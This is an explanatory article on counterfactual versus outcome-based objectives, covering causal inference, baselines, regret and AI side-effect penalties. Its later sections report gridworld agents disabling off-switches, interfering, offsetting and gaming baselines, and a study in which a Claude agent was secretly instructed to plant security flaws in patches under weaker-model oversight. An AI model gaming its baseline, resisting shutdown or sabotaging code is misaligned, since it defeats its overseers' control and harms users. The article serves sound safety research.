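# Objectives defined over actual outcomes versus comparisons with counterfactual baselines

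## Scoring what happens and scoring the difference made

An objective is a rule for scoring an agent, which is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Most objectives depend only on results. For example, a salesperson earns commission on sales, and a chess program gets a point for a win. Other objectives compare the result with what would have happened had the agent acted differently. Both kinds are used in statistics, medicine, law and the design of artificial intelligence (AI), and they can favour different actions.

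Suppose a family goes away for the summer and leaves a caretaker in charge of the garden. When they return, they could judge the caretaker by the state of the garden, or by how much better it is than it would have been if nobody had touched it. After a wet summer the garden may be lush, but it would have been nearly as lush with no care. The lawn may be brown after a drought, even though the caretaker's watering is the only reason anything is alive.

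The state of the garden is a factual objective, meaning one computed only from the action taken and its outcome. The improvement over neglect is a counterfactual objective, which also depends on what would have happened under a different action. The baseline is the state, outcome or policy that the actual result is compared with, here the untended garden. The default action is the one whose outcome serves as the baseline, here leaving the garden alone. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) point out in *Counterfactual harm* that a factual objective can be computed from records of actions and outcomes alone, while a counterfactual one generally requires a causal model of how actions produce outcomes.

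Statisticians write Y(a) for the outcome an individual would have under action a, and call the outcomes under all available actions the individual's potential outcomes. For example, a garden in a given summer has an outcome if tended and an outcome if untended, but nobody ever observes both. Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, use this notation to separate two kinds of loss (a score where lower is better). A standard loss depends on the decision and the potential outcome under that decision, while a counterfactual loss depends on the decision and all the potential outcomes.

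Koch and Imai give the example of a judge who can release an arrestee, release them under supervision, or detain them until trial. Suppose the judge detains two people, one who would have committed a crime if released and one who would not have, and neither commits a crime before trial. A standard loss gives the two detentions the same score because the decision and the outcome are the same. Koch and Imai's counterfactual loss adds a penalty for detaining the person who would not have committed a crime, because a more lenient decision would also have led to no crime. A much older loss of this type is regret, the difference between the best outcome any available action would have produced and the actual outcome.

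### Prediction and hindsight

The meaning of "What would the garden have looked like untended?" depends on when it is asked. In May, before the summer starts, it asks for a forecast, and a good answer averages over all the summers that might come. In September, it asks about this particular summer, and the person answering can use what they saw.

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, illustrate the gap with a driver who takes Sepulveda Boulevard instead of the freeway, gets home in an hour, and concludes that the freeway would have been better. The slow trip is evidence that the freeway might have been slow too, perhaps because a brush fire had made traffic heavy across the city. The driver should therefore use it to update the estimate of the freeway time made before the trip. The updated estimate is the expected freeway time given that the driver took Sepulveda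 and needed an hour. A randomised experiment that sent drivers down one road or the other would yield the average time on each road but not this quantity, because no driver takes both roads at once.

The confusion has practical consequences. Driving world models generate the video a car's camera would record if the car followed a given path, and developers often present them as able to show what would have happened in a recorded drive. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, tested this in a simulator, where they could rerun the same scene with a different manoeuvre and see what actually happened. In one case, a red car came out of a side street partway through the recording. It still came out when they reran the scene with the camera car accelerating, but the generated video left it out. The model had received only the opening of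 the recording and the new path, and nothing in the opening revealed the red car. Both models they tested had this problem. Zhang and colleagues recovered much of what was missing by supplying evidence from the rest of the recording, without any retraining.

### Three steps, with numbers

To answer the September question one needs a structural causal model: a set of equations and chance terms that fixes what happens under every action, including actions not taken. The garden needs only one equation. Let A be the number of days a week the caretaker works, let U stand for the weather and everything else outside the caretaker's control, and let Y be the state of the garden on a scale of 0 to 100. The numbers are invented:

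Y = 10A + U, where U averages 40 over many summers.

In May, the forecast is that the garden will score 70 if a caretaker works three days a week and 40 if it is left untended. The caretaker does work three days a week, and in September the garden scores 60. Pearl and colleagues describe three steps for calculating what would have happened.

1. Abduction: infer the chance term from what was observed. Since 60 = 30 + U, this summer's U was 30. It was a poor summer.
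2. Action: replace the actual action with the alternative, here A = 0, and leave everything else in the model alone.
3. Prediction: recompute the outcome with the inferred chance term. Y = 0 + 30 = 30.

The untended garden would have scored 30, so the caretaker made a difference of 30 points. A family that skipped the first step would compare the actual 60 with the May forecast of 40 for an untended garden and credit the caretaker with only 20, blaming the caretaker for the 10 points lost to bad weather. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) makes the general point that, without the abduction step, the procedure answers only the ordinary question about the effect of an action.

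The evidence often does not determine a single value of U. If the family had noted only that the garden scored above 50, U could have been anything above 20. Abduction would then yield a range of values with updated probabilities, and the answer would be an average over them.

The same arithmetic works with more variables. Pearl and colleagues apply it to a student called Joe. In their model, time in a remedial programme and homework both raise an exam score, and all three are measured in standard deviations from the average. The score equals 0.7 times programme time plus 0.4 times homework plus a chance term. Joe has programme time 0.5, homework 1 and a score of 1.5, so his chance term is 1.5 − 0.35 − 0.4 = 0.75. If he had doubled his homework, his score would have been 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.9. Researchers can estimate the coefficients from data on many students, then calculate Joe's chance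 term from his own record.

In the garden equation, the effects of weather and work add together, so we can find the counterfactual outcome by taking the observed outcome and adding the difference between the forecasts for the two actions. This gives 60 + (40 − 70) = 30, which is correct, without working out U. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) studies this shortcut for systems such as a boat pushed by an unseen current.

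The shortcut fails when the weather changes how much the work achieves. Suppose instead that Y = (1 + A) × U, with U averaging 20. The May forecasts are now 80 for three days a week and 20 for neglect. If the garden again scores 60, then U was 15, so the untended garden would have scored 15 and the caretaker made a difference of 45 points rather than the average 60. The shortcut wrongly gives 60 + (20 − 80) = 0 for the untended garden. The paper's own example of this problem is a worn motor that delivers only a fraction of the commanded output.

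So the answer depends on the equation, and data on outcomes may not reveal which equation is right. *Counterfactual World Models* gives an example. Let U be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and let the outcome under the first action be U. Under the second action, the outcome is either U again or 1 − U, depending on the mechanism. Either way, the outcomes under each action are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no amount of data on the separate actions can distinguish the two mechanisms. But if an individual's outcome under the first action is 0.9, their outcome under the second would be 0.9 by one mechanism and 0.1 by the other. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) therefore treats the three steps as the definition of a counterfactual within a given model, and warns that the answers depend heavily on how the chance terms enter the model.

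Even with the right equation, somebody has to choose the default action, and the score depends on that choice. In the additive garden's poor summer, where U was 30, the caretaker's work scores +30 compared with neglect. The same work scores +10 compared with a predecessor who worked two days a week and would have left the garden at 50, and −20 compared with a keen neighbour who would have worked five days and reached 80.

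Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever poses the question, just as statisticians choose whether to measure a treatment's effect against a placebo or another drug. "Do nothing" is often the natural default, but not always. Suppose a passer-by with no duty of care leaves a patient untreated and the patient dies. The default is no treatment, so the passer-by did the patient no harm relative to it. If a doctor whose guidelines required treatment leaves the same patient untreated, the default is treatment, and the expected harm is above zero.

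### Subtracting a baseline, or scoring in another world

Designers of automated agents want comparisons for two reasons. A comparison can avoid blaming an agent for what it did not cause, such as an investment loss that would have happened anyway in a falling market. It can also remove an agent's reason to influence things it should leave alone, such as the opinions of the person scoring it. Different constructions serve these two purposes, but people often confuse them because both are called "counterfactual".

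One construction subtracts a baseline from the actual result, as the family does when it takes 30 from 60. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) uses it in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and reward. Its example is a planet with three suns, whose chaotic motion brings lethal heat and cold without warning. Someone who took shelter a day too late and barely survived could imagine what would happen under new skies, but would have to predict the motion of three suns to do so. Asking whether sheltering a day earlier would have helped, given how the suns actually moved, is easier. The method predicts the rewards that alternative actions would have earned under the same chance events in the environment, and subtracts them from the reward the agent received. Richens and colleagues' measure of harm also compares the actual outcome with a baseline, but it counts only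 shortfalls. This lets it distinguish two treatments with equal recovery rates when only one of them kills patients who would otherwise have lived.

The other construction scores the agent only on what happens in the counterfactual world. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes agents that model a world deliberately different from the real one, find the action that would do best there, and then take that action in the real world. He separately lists earlier designs that add counterfactual terms to an agent's reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, apply the idea to a question-answering system that earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this removes the incentive to steer events because the actual state of the world has no effect on the reward.

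The two constructions differ sharply if the family scores the garden by eye. Suppose the garden deserves 60, but the caretaker charms the family while showing them round, and they give it 75. Subtracting the 30 that an untended garden would have got leaves the caretaker with 45, of which 15 points come from the tour. This removes the effect of the weather but not the effect of the charm. Now suppose the score is instead the rating the family would have given had they come home to the same garden and never met the caretaker. That is 60 with or without the tour, so charm earns nothing, but the drought lowers the caretaker's score again. This score also ignores how the family's evening actually went, so the caretaker would lose nothing by being rude to them.

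Some designs score the actual outcome by a standard taken from a counterfactual world. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) illustrates the reason with an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour can write the contents itself, whereas an agent told to maximise the reward written there an hour ago cannot change its instructions. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that works out which reward function its user would have installed had the agent followed a known safe policy, and pursues that one. In the paper's example, that function would have rewarded collecting diamonds, so the agent tries to collect diamonds and gains nothing by tampering with the reward function actually installed.

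## When a comparison changes what an agent chooses

Subtracting a baseline changes an agent's score, but often doesn't change what the agent should do. Suppose an agent can choose between an option worth 10 and an option worth 7, and the baseline is 8. The options score 10 and 7 on a factual objective, and +2 and −1 after subtracting the baseline. The first option scores 3 points higher either way, and would still do so if the baseline were 50.

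The same holds when outcomes are uncertain. Let Y(a) be the outcome under action a, let B be the baseline, and let E stand for the average over everything that might happen. The average of a difference equals the difference of the averages, so

E[Y(a) − B] = E[Y(a)] − E[B].

If E[B] is the same whichever action the agent takes, subtracting it changes every action's score by the same amount. The action with the highest E[Y(a)] therefore also has the highest E[Y(a) − B].

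This proof works even if the baseline is uncertain and rises and falls with the outcome. Good weather improves both tended and untended gardens, but a caretaker deciding in May how many days to work can ignore the untended garden. Koch and Imai note more generally that any part of a loss that does not depend on the decision can be ignored when comparing decisions, even if no data would let us estimate its size.

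Medical trials often compare a treatment with a placebo. Richens and colleagues note that the treatment with the largest average effect over placebo is also the one with the best average outcome. In their example, 50% of untreated patients recover, and 80% recover under either of two treatments. Both treatments have an effect of 30 percentage points, so comparing them with the placebo gives no reason to prefer either, although one of them kills some patients who would have recovered on their own.

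Subtracting a baseline can still be useful, because it gives a fairer picture of what the caretaker achieved and, in reinforcement learning, can speed up training by removing noise. But it can change the best action only if one of the proof's four conditions fails: the score is a plain average of differences, the baseline is the same whatever the agent does, the outcome is the one that actually happens, and all the options share one baseline. Proposals for counterfactual objectives differ in which of these conditions they drop.

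### Gains and losses that count differently

Suppose an agent's score is the value of the outcome minus w points for each point of distance from the baseline, in either direction. If the baseline is 8, an option worth 10 is 2 points away and scores 10 − 2w, while an option worth 7 is 1 point away and scores 7 − w, so the agent chooses the option worth 7 once w exceeds 3. Penalties for side effects often have this form.

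Measures of harm count only shortfalls from the baseline. Suppose the baseline is again 8, a safe option always yields 9, and a gamble yields 4 or 16 with equal chance. The gamble has the higher average, 10 against 9, and subtracting 8 from both doesn't change that. But the gamble falls 4 short of the baseline half the time, an average shortfall of 2, while the safe option never falls short. If we subtract one extra point for each point of shortfall, the gamble scores 8 and the safe option scores 9, so the agent chooses the safe option.

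With this kind of scoring, the average baseline is no longer enough to determine the agent's choice. Suppose the baseline is 2 whenever the gamble would yield 4, and 14 whenever it would yield 16. The baseline still averages 8, but the gamble never falls short of it. The safe option falls 5 short half the time and scores 9 − 2.5 = 6.5, so the agent chooses the gamble, which scores 10.

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, give an example where counting losses more heavily than gains seems absurd. A player who faces a 1 in 6 chance of death can switch to a game with a 1 in 7 chance. If the two games are independent, switching has a 6 in 42 chance of saving the player and a 5 in 42 chance of killing them. Counting these outcomes equally favours switching by 1/42, which is the difference between the two risks of death. If a death caused by switching counts twice as much as a life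 saved, the score for switching is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, and the player should stay with the more dangerous game.

Gelman and Mikhaeil propose averaging first and comparing afterwards. Each game then has a single survival probability, 5/6 or 6/7, and switching to the second is a gain. They do not think this is right in every case. One snakebite antidote might fail in the 1/6 of people with a certain genetic condition, and another in the 1/7 with a different, unrelated condition. The survival probabilities are the same as in the games, but switching antidotes would kill particular people whom the old one would have saved, and there may be a reason to give those deaths extra weight.

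Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend the heavier weighting by applying the same numbers to a bail hearing. Suppose 5/6 of arrestees would avoid rearrest if released, and 6/7 would if the judge required cash bail. Under the same independence assumption, bail prevents a rearrest for 6 people in 42 and causes one for 5 in 42. A judge might reasonably prefer release because they think harm caused by the state's coercion is worse than harm the state fails to prevent. Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about when it matters that the people harmed are different from the people helped. In roulette it is hard to see why this would matter, since these "people" differ only in where the cylinder stops.

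Unequal weighting may also explain some choices people make. In experiments Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1979, most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Let $3,000 be worth u to someone, $4,000 be worth v, and getting nothing be worth 0. The first choice requires u > 0.8v. The second requires 0.25u < 0.2v, which means u < 0.8v, so no values of u and v fit both.

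Koch and colleagues show that a formula Bell proposed in 1982 can fit both choices. It adds 1 − exp(−λr) to the money received, where r is the amount received minus what the other option would have paid, and λ is positive. When r is positive, the extra term never exceeds 1, but when r is negative, it is a penalty that grows exponentially as r falls. If the two lotteries are independent, the formula reproduces the observed choices for any λ of at least 0.003. A regret term proportional to r would not reproduce them, because it would leave the options ranked by average payout, which favours the $4,000 gamble both times.

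The averaging step matters too. A very cautious agent might look only at each option's worst case, and Koch and Imai point out that a baseline can then affect the agent's choice even if the agent has no influence on the baseline. For example, one planting plan might yield 10 in a wet summer and 2 in a dry one, while another yields 5 and 3. The cautious agent chooses the second plan because its worst yield is 3 rather than 2. But if neglect would have yielded 8 in a wet summer and 1 in a dry one, the first plan's improvements over neglect are 2 and 1, and the second plan's are −3 and 2. If the agent compares worst improvements instead of worst yields, it switches to the first plan.

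### A baseline that the agent can move

An agent that makes several decisions may be able to change the baseline for later ones. Suppose it would end up with an outcome of 10 against a baseline of 8, a gain of 2, but can first lower the baseline to 3 by giving up 1 unit of the outcome. This reduces the outcome to 9 but raises the gain to 9 − 3 = 6. An agent scored on the outcome alone would not make this trade.

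Baseline gaming means changing the baseline to score better. If the family compares the garden with what would have grown untended from its state in May, the caretaker could game the baseline by digging up the flower beds in April. People who help set the benchmark for their own rewards face the same temptation.

The temptation depends on when the baseline is fixed. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start, it stays at 8 whatever the agent does later. Paying therefore cuts the gain from 2 to 1, and the cancellation result applies again.

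An agent can also reduce its regret without getting a better outcome. *choice begets regret*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes hypothetical people with identical preferences but different opportunities. John, a child of subsistence farmers, takes over the family farm, which is worth 100 to him, when his best option was worth 110. Liam, a child of professionals in a rich country, becomes a software developer, worth 300, when his best option was running a spaceship company, worth 1,000. John's regret is 10 and Liam's is 700, although Liam is much better off. With a fixed set of options, minimising regret is the same as maximising value. But a person who cared only about regret and could choose between these two lives would choose John's. A comment on the post suggests that people do something similar when they avoid new opportunities.

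A scoring rule can also give each action a different baseline without any manipulation by the agent. Suppose three options are worth 2, 9 and 10, and the rule compares each with the next one down, giving the lowest a score of 0. The scores are 0, 7 and 1, so the option worth 9 ranks above the one worth 10. The loss that Koch and Imai propose for judges has a similar feature, because its penalty for needless severity never applies to release, the most lenient decision. A third option is essential because an ordinary loss can reproduce the ranking when there are only two.

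### Scoring an outcome that did not happen

Suppose a tutor can spend an hour on exercises or on entertaining stories, and pupils would rate the hour 7 for exercises and 10 for stories. Subtracting a baseline of 8 from both ratings gives −1 and +2, so stories still score higher. Now suppose the school instead scores the tutor on the rating pupils would have given if they had skipped the last ten minutes of jokes and seen only their exam results. That rating is 7 after exercises and 4 after stories, so exercises score higher.

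Nothing cancels here because the score does not include the actual rating. Armstrong and O'Rorke's question-answering system, which earns reward only when nobody reads its answer, uses the same approach. This approach changes behaviour only if the actions rank differently in the two worlds. If stories also led to better exam results, the tutor would tell stories under either scheme.

### Different baselines for different people

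Suppose a charity can help only one of three people. Ann would score 1 without help and 2 with it, Ben would score 5 without help and 9 with it, and Cal would score 9 without help and 10 with it. If the charity chooses the person with the best outcome after help, it helps Cal. If it chooses the person who is worst off without help, it helps Ann. Either choice adds 1 point. If it compares each person's scores with and without help and chooses the largest gain, it helps Ben, which adds 4 points.

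Subtracting baselines matters here because the baselines differ, at 1 for Ann, 5 for Ben and 9 for Cal. The charity could avoid the subtraction by adding up the outcomes of all three people. The total would be 16 if it helped Ann or Cal and 19 if it helped Ben, so the charity would also choose Ben under this factual objective. It needs the comparison only when it scores people one at a time.

Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, studied a choice of this kind with data on over 53,000 students at community colleges in New York. The students received either ordinary emails or additional reminders to renew their applications for financial aid. The reminders raised the share who filed by the deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017, and from 38% to 50% in 2018. Athey and colleagues then asked which students a college should remind if it could not remind everyone. Choosing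 those least likely to file on their own worked very poorly. The best policy put students with a middling chance of filing on their own first and those with a low chance last. They estimated that in 2017, reminding half the students in this order would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding them all.

In a simple model that did well in the study, a reminder multiplies every student's odds of filing by the same factor. Doubling the odds would raise a 10% chance of filing to 18%, a 50% chance to 67%, and a 90% chance to 95%. The student who starts at 50% gains the most, as Ben does.

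Choosing well does not require accurate estimates of these gains. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) points out that biased estimates can still lead to the best choice if they preserve the order of the options. A charity that overestimated all three gains as 2, 8 and 2 would still help Ben.

There can be good reasons to help Ann anyway. A charity would choose her if it valued a point for Ann more than four times as highly as a point for Ben. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) examined this trade-off in a cash transfer programme in Kenya. They found that choosing recipients only by deprivation was unattractive by standard measures of social welfare, unless the planner had an extremely strong preference for redistribution.

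A comparison can also decide whether someone takes part. Suppose a project would pay a freelancer 7, and the work they would have to give up would pay 8. A freelancer who accepts any project with a positive score would accept this one if its score were its pay, 7, but refuse it if the score were its pay minus that of the other work, 7 − 8 = −1. The freelancer would also refuse the project if they listed both jobs as options and chose the one that paid more, which requires no subtraction.

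## Three baselines for penalising side effects

A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room quickly has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. Breaking the vase is a side effect, meaning a change to the world that the task did not require and the reward does not account for. A designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to penalise unnecessary change in general.

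The usual method, impact regularisation, subtracts a penalty for change from the task reward. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most proposals:

total reward at step t = R(sₜ) − λ × d(sₜ, bₜ).

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, R is the reward the designer specified, and bₜ is the baseline state. The function d measures how far sₜ deviates from bₜ, and λ sets how much that deviation counts against the task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the baseline here is a reference point for measuring impact, not a level of performance to beat. The baseline does not cancel out, because the penalty is a distance rather than a plain difference.

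*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts the vase with an omelette, which nobody can make without breaking eggs. Suppose the direct route across the room is worth 10 and the detour 9, the broken vase is a deviation of 1, and λ is 5. The direct route then scores 5, less than the detour's 9, so the robot takes the detour. If an omelette is worth 50 and the broken eggs are also a deviation of 1, making the omelette scores 45, so the robot still breaks the eggs.

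### Two conveyor belts

Let N(s, k) be the state the world would reach from state s if the agent did nothing for k steps. (If chance plays a part, N is a distribution over states.) Researchers have mainly used three baselines:

- Starting state: bₜ = s₀, the state of the world when the agent began.
- Inaction: bₜ = N(s₀, t), the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted.
- Stepwise inaction: bₜ = N(sₜ₋₁, 1), the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

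The starting state actually occurred, but the other two baselines are counterfactual. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise baseline in *Conservative Agency*. Krakovna and colleagues adopted it in a later version of their paper and used two small simulated worlds to show what goes wrong with the simpler baselines.

In the first world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and can get there equally fast whether or not it pushes the sushi off the belt on the way. If the baseline is the starting state, in which the sushi is uneaten, the agent is penalised when the customer eats it, because nobody can then restore it. The agent can avoid this penalty by pushing the dish off the belt. It therefore has an interference incentive, which is a reason to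 stop changes that it did not cause. The inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the customer would also have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

In the second world, the belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The starting state works well as a baseline because the vase was intact at the start and the agent keeps it that way. The inaction baseline does not work well because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation.

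Suppose an intact vase deviates from a broken one by 1, λ is 1, and nothing else counts. Without the agent, the vase would break at step 4. An agent that rescues it at step 2 and leaves it safe loses 1 point at each of the 17 steps from 4 to 20, and finishes with 33. If the agent instead puts the vase back on the belt and it breaks at step 6, the agent loses points only at steps 4 and 5, and finishes with 48. Collecting the reward for saving the vase and then destroying it is an example of offsetting, in which an agent undoes the effects of its own actions to return to the baseline.

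With the stepwise baseline, the agent loses 1 point when it takes the vase off the belt, because doing nothing at that step would have left the vase to break. The next comparison starts with the vase already safe, so an agent that stands still loses nothing more and finishes with 49 points, while one that puts the vase back loses another point. The sushi is safe too, because the belt carries it forward whether the agent walks or stands still, and pushing it off would deviate from the baseline. For this to work, the penalty must count breakage that happens some steps later, so both groups of researchers project the two states forward before comparing them.

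Some offsetting is desirable, however. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. Under the inaction baseline, it has a reason to close the door. They suggest that an agent should undo the steps it took on the way to its task, such as opening the door, but not the results of the task, such as the rescued vase. None of the three baselines makes this distinction.

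One proposed solution keeps the inaction baseline, which allows all offsetting, and rewards the agent for as long as the task stays done. The agent would then lose reward if it put the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no state that marks completion, and that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being shut down.

### Measuring the deviation

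A simple way to measure deviation is to check whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. But this unreachability measure hits its maximum with the first irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking more.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead. It considers every possible state x and measures how much harder x has become to reach:

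d(s, b) = average over all x of max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0).

In the simplest version, reach(s, x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it cannot. A room with two vases has four possible states: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. All four are reachable while both vases are intact. After the agent breaks one vase, two remain reachable, so the penalty is 2/4. After it breaks both, only one remains reachable, so the penalty is 3/4. A discounted version counts a state as less reachable the more steps it takes to get there, so it also penalises changes that the agent could reverse with some effort.

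Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could still collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty is

sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|.

Turner and colleagues divide this by the total value available after doing nothing, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards do not matter. The idea is that actions with large effects, such as spilling paint in a factory, change the agent's ability to pursue many different goals, so they are likely to change its ability to pursue the one the designer should have specified but did not.

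Relative reachability counts only losses, whereas attainable utility preservation also counts gains. Suppose three auxiliary goals would each be worth 10 if the agent did nothing, and an action changes their values to 4, 10 and 12. The total penalty is 8 if all changes count and 6 if only losses do. The choice matters most when people are about to switch the agent off. Suppose doing nothing leads to shutdown almost at once, leaving each goal worth 1, while disabling the off-switch keeps each at 10. The penalty for disabling the switch is then 27 if all changes count and zero if only losses do. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that counting gains also discourages changes that people would welcome.

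### Gridworld results, 2018 to 2020

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and measure in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. Besides the two conveyor belts, they used a world in which a box blocks the agent's path. If the agent takes the shortest route, it pushes the box into a corner and can't get it out again. A slightly longer route lets it push the box somewhere it can be moved back from. They averaged the results over 20 runs and scaled them so that 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is the unwanted behaviour.

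| World and measure | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, relative reachability or attainable utility | 0.8 | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Vase, discounted relative reachability | 0.98 | high | 0 | high |
| Box, relative reachability or attainable utility | 0 | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Box, unreachability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents without a penalty did well on both conveyor belts, so the penalties caused the failures there. A penalty prevented damage only in the box world. The inaction baseline did not cause offsetting when the measure counted only states that the agent could no longer reach at all. Taking the vase off the belt then incurred no penalty to offset, because the agent could always put it back.

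These scores also somewhat overstate how well the penalties work. For each penalty and world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of λ and kept the one that gave the best true performance, which the agent could not observe. A designer who could measure true performance would have less need for a penalty.

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five gridworlds, and attainable utility preservation with the stepwise baseline achieved the best outcome in every one. With the starting-state baseline, the agent blocked a pallet that was already moving across the room. With the inaction baseline, it put a rescued vase back on its belt. When the penalty counted only losses, the agent disabled its off-switch.

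Under the starting-state baseline, Krakovna and colleagues found that their agents left the off-switch alone, while Turner and colleagues found that theirs disabled it unless the penalty weight λ was above 1. The choice of weights may explain the difference, since Krakovna and colleagues tried values up to 300 and Turner and colleagues used 0.67 by default.

A large penalty weight λ can stop the agent from finishing its task. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to 0. The scaled penalty is then exactly λ, so the agent's net reward for finishing is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, this reward is negative and the agent never finishes.

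*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a set of much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. With just one random auxiliary reward, the agent completed its task while avoiding many side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) instead proposes rewarding an agent for remaining able to carry out tasks it might receive later, and using a baseline to filter out changes the agent did not cause. The paper proves that this avoids interference incentives in worlds without chance events, but leaves open how to choose the baseline.

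### Adjusting the weight during use

Attainable utility preservation is hard to apply to a language model doing a real task, because nobody can calculate its Q-values or knows what λ should be. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) changes both. In its method, an agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. A group of overseers, which can be weaker models, also scores each action. An action's penalty is the sum of the differences between each overseer's score for that action and its score for a designated baseline action. The system chooses the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty.

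The weight then changes with experience:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α).

Here ℓₜ is the harm done by the last action, from 0 to 1; α is the rate of harm the user will tolerate; and η is a step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.27 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.03. The weight λ therefore stays level on average when one action in ten is harmful.

This rule comes with a guarantee. Overman and Bayati assume that the baseline action never does harm and that every other action carries some penalty. Above some threshold, which they write λ̄, the system therefore always chooses the baseline action, no harm occurs, and λ falls again. So λ can never climb far above λ̄. Since λ rises whenever harm exceeds the target, the total excess is limited too. If λ starts at λ₀, the average harm over the first n actions is at most

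α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n,

whatever situations the agent meets. The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows.

Overman and Bayati first tested the method on 300 real software issues. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each issue, with different amounts of effort. In about half the cases, the agent had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The overseers' scores came from ten reviews by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and the lowest-effort patch was the baseline action.

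| Rule for choosing a patch | Flawed patches deployed | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method came close to its targets, but the reviews seem to have added little beyond that. A system could ignore the reviews, use the most thorough patch for a randomly chosen one in eleven issues, and use the baseline for the rest. It would also deploy flawed patches 5% of the time, and it would solve about 13.5% of issues. Using the reviews at that target raises the share of issues solved by less than one percentage point, or two or three issues out of 300.

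One possible reason is that the penalty counts differences in both directions. A patch that reviewers trust much more than the baseline is penalised as much as one they trust much less. Counting gains in attainable utility discourages an agent from resisting shutdown, but it is less clear why a patch should be penalised for good reviews.

The results were better in text-based adventure games with moral choices. In one game, an unconstrained agent had a violation rate of 21.5% and earned a reward of 54.0. With a target rate of 15%, violations fell to 12.7% and the reward was 55.5. In a second game, a target of 10% reduced violations from 30.0% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of its reward.

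Overman and Bayati also compared their changing weight with a fixed one in a gridworld where the number of animals the agent might harm rises and falls with the seasons. At nearly equal rates of harm, about 23%, the agent earned a reward of 70 with the changing weight and 62 with the fixed one. The fixed weight made the agent too cautious in winter, when there were few animals, and the agent once stood still for 33 steps in a row.

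The choice of baseline action made little difference to the rate of harm. In the software test, four ways of choosing it gave between 9.8% and 11.1% flawed patches, against a target of 10%. This is largely expected, because the update rule adjusts λ until the target is met. A poor baseline would be more likely to affect the number of issues solved, which Overman and Bayati do not report for each choice.

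The guarantee also requires someone to find out after each action whether it did harm. In the software test, the researchers knew which patches contained flaws because they had arranged for them, but an unnoticed flaw would never raise λ. Overman and Bayati add that controlling a long-run average is a poor defence against rare catastrophes.

Overman and Bayati's baseline also serves a different purpose from the earlier ones. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* uses its baseline to separate the agent's effects from everything else, so it describes the baseline as what happens by default, which may be bad. Overman and Bayati need a fallback that is known to be harmless.

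### Other recent uses

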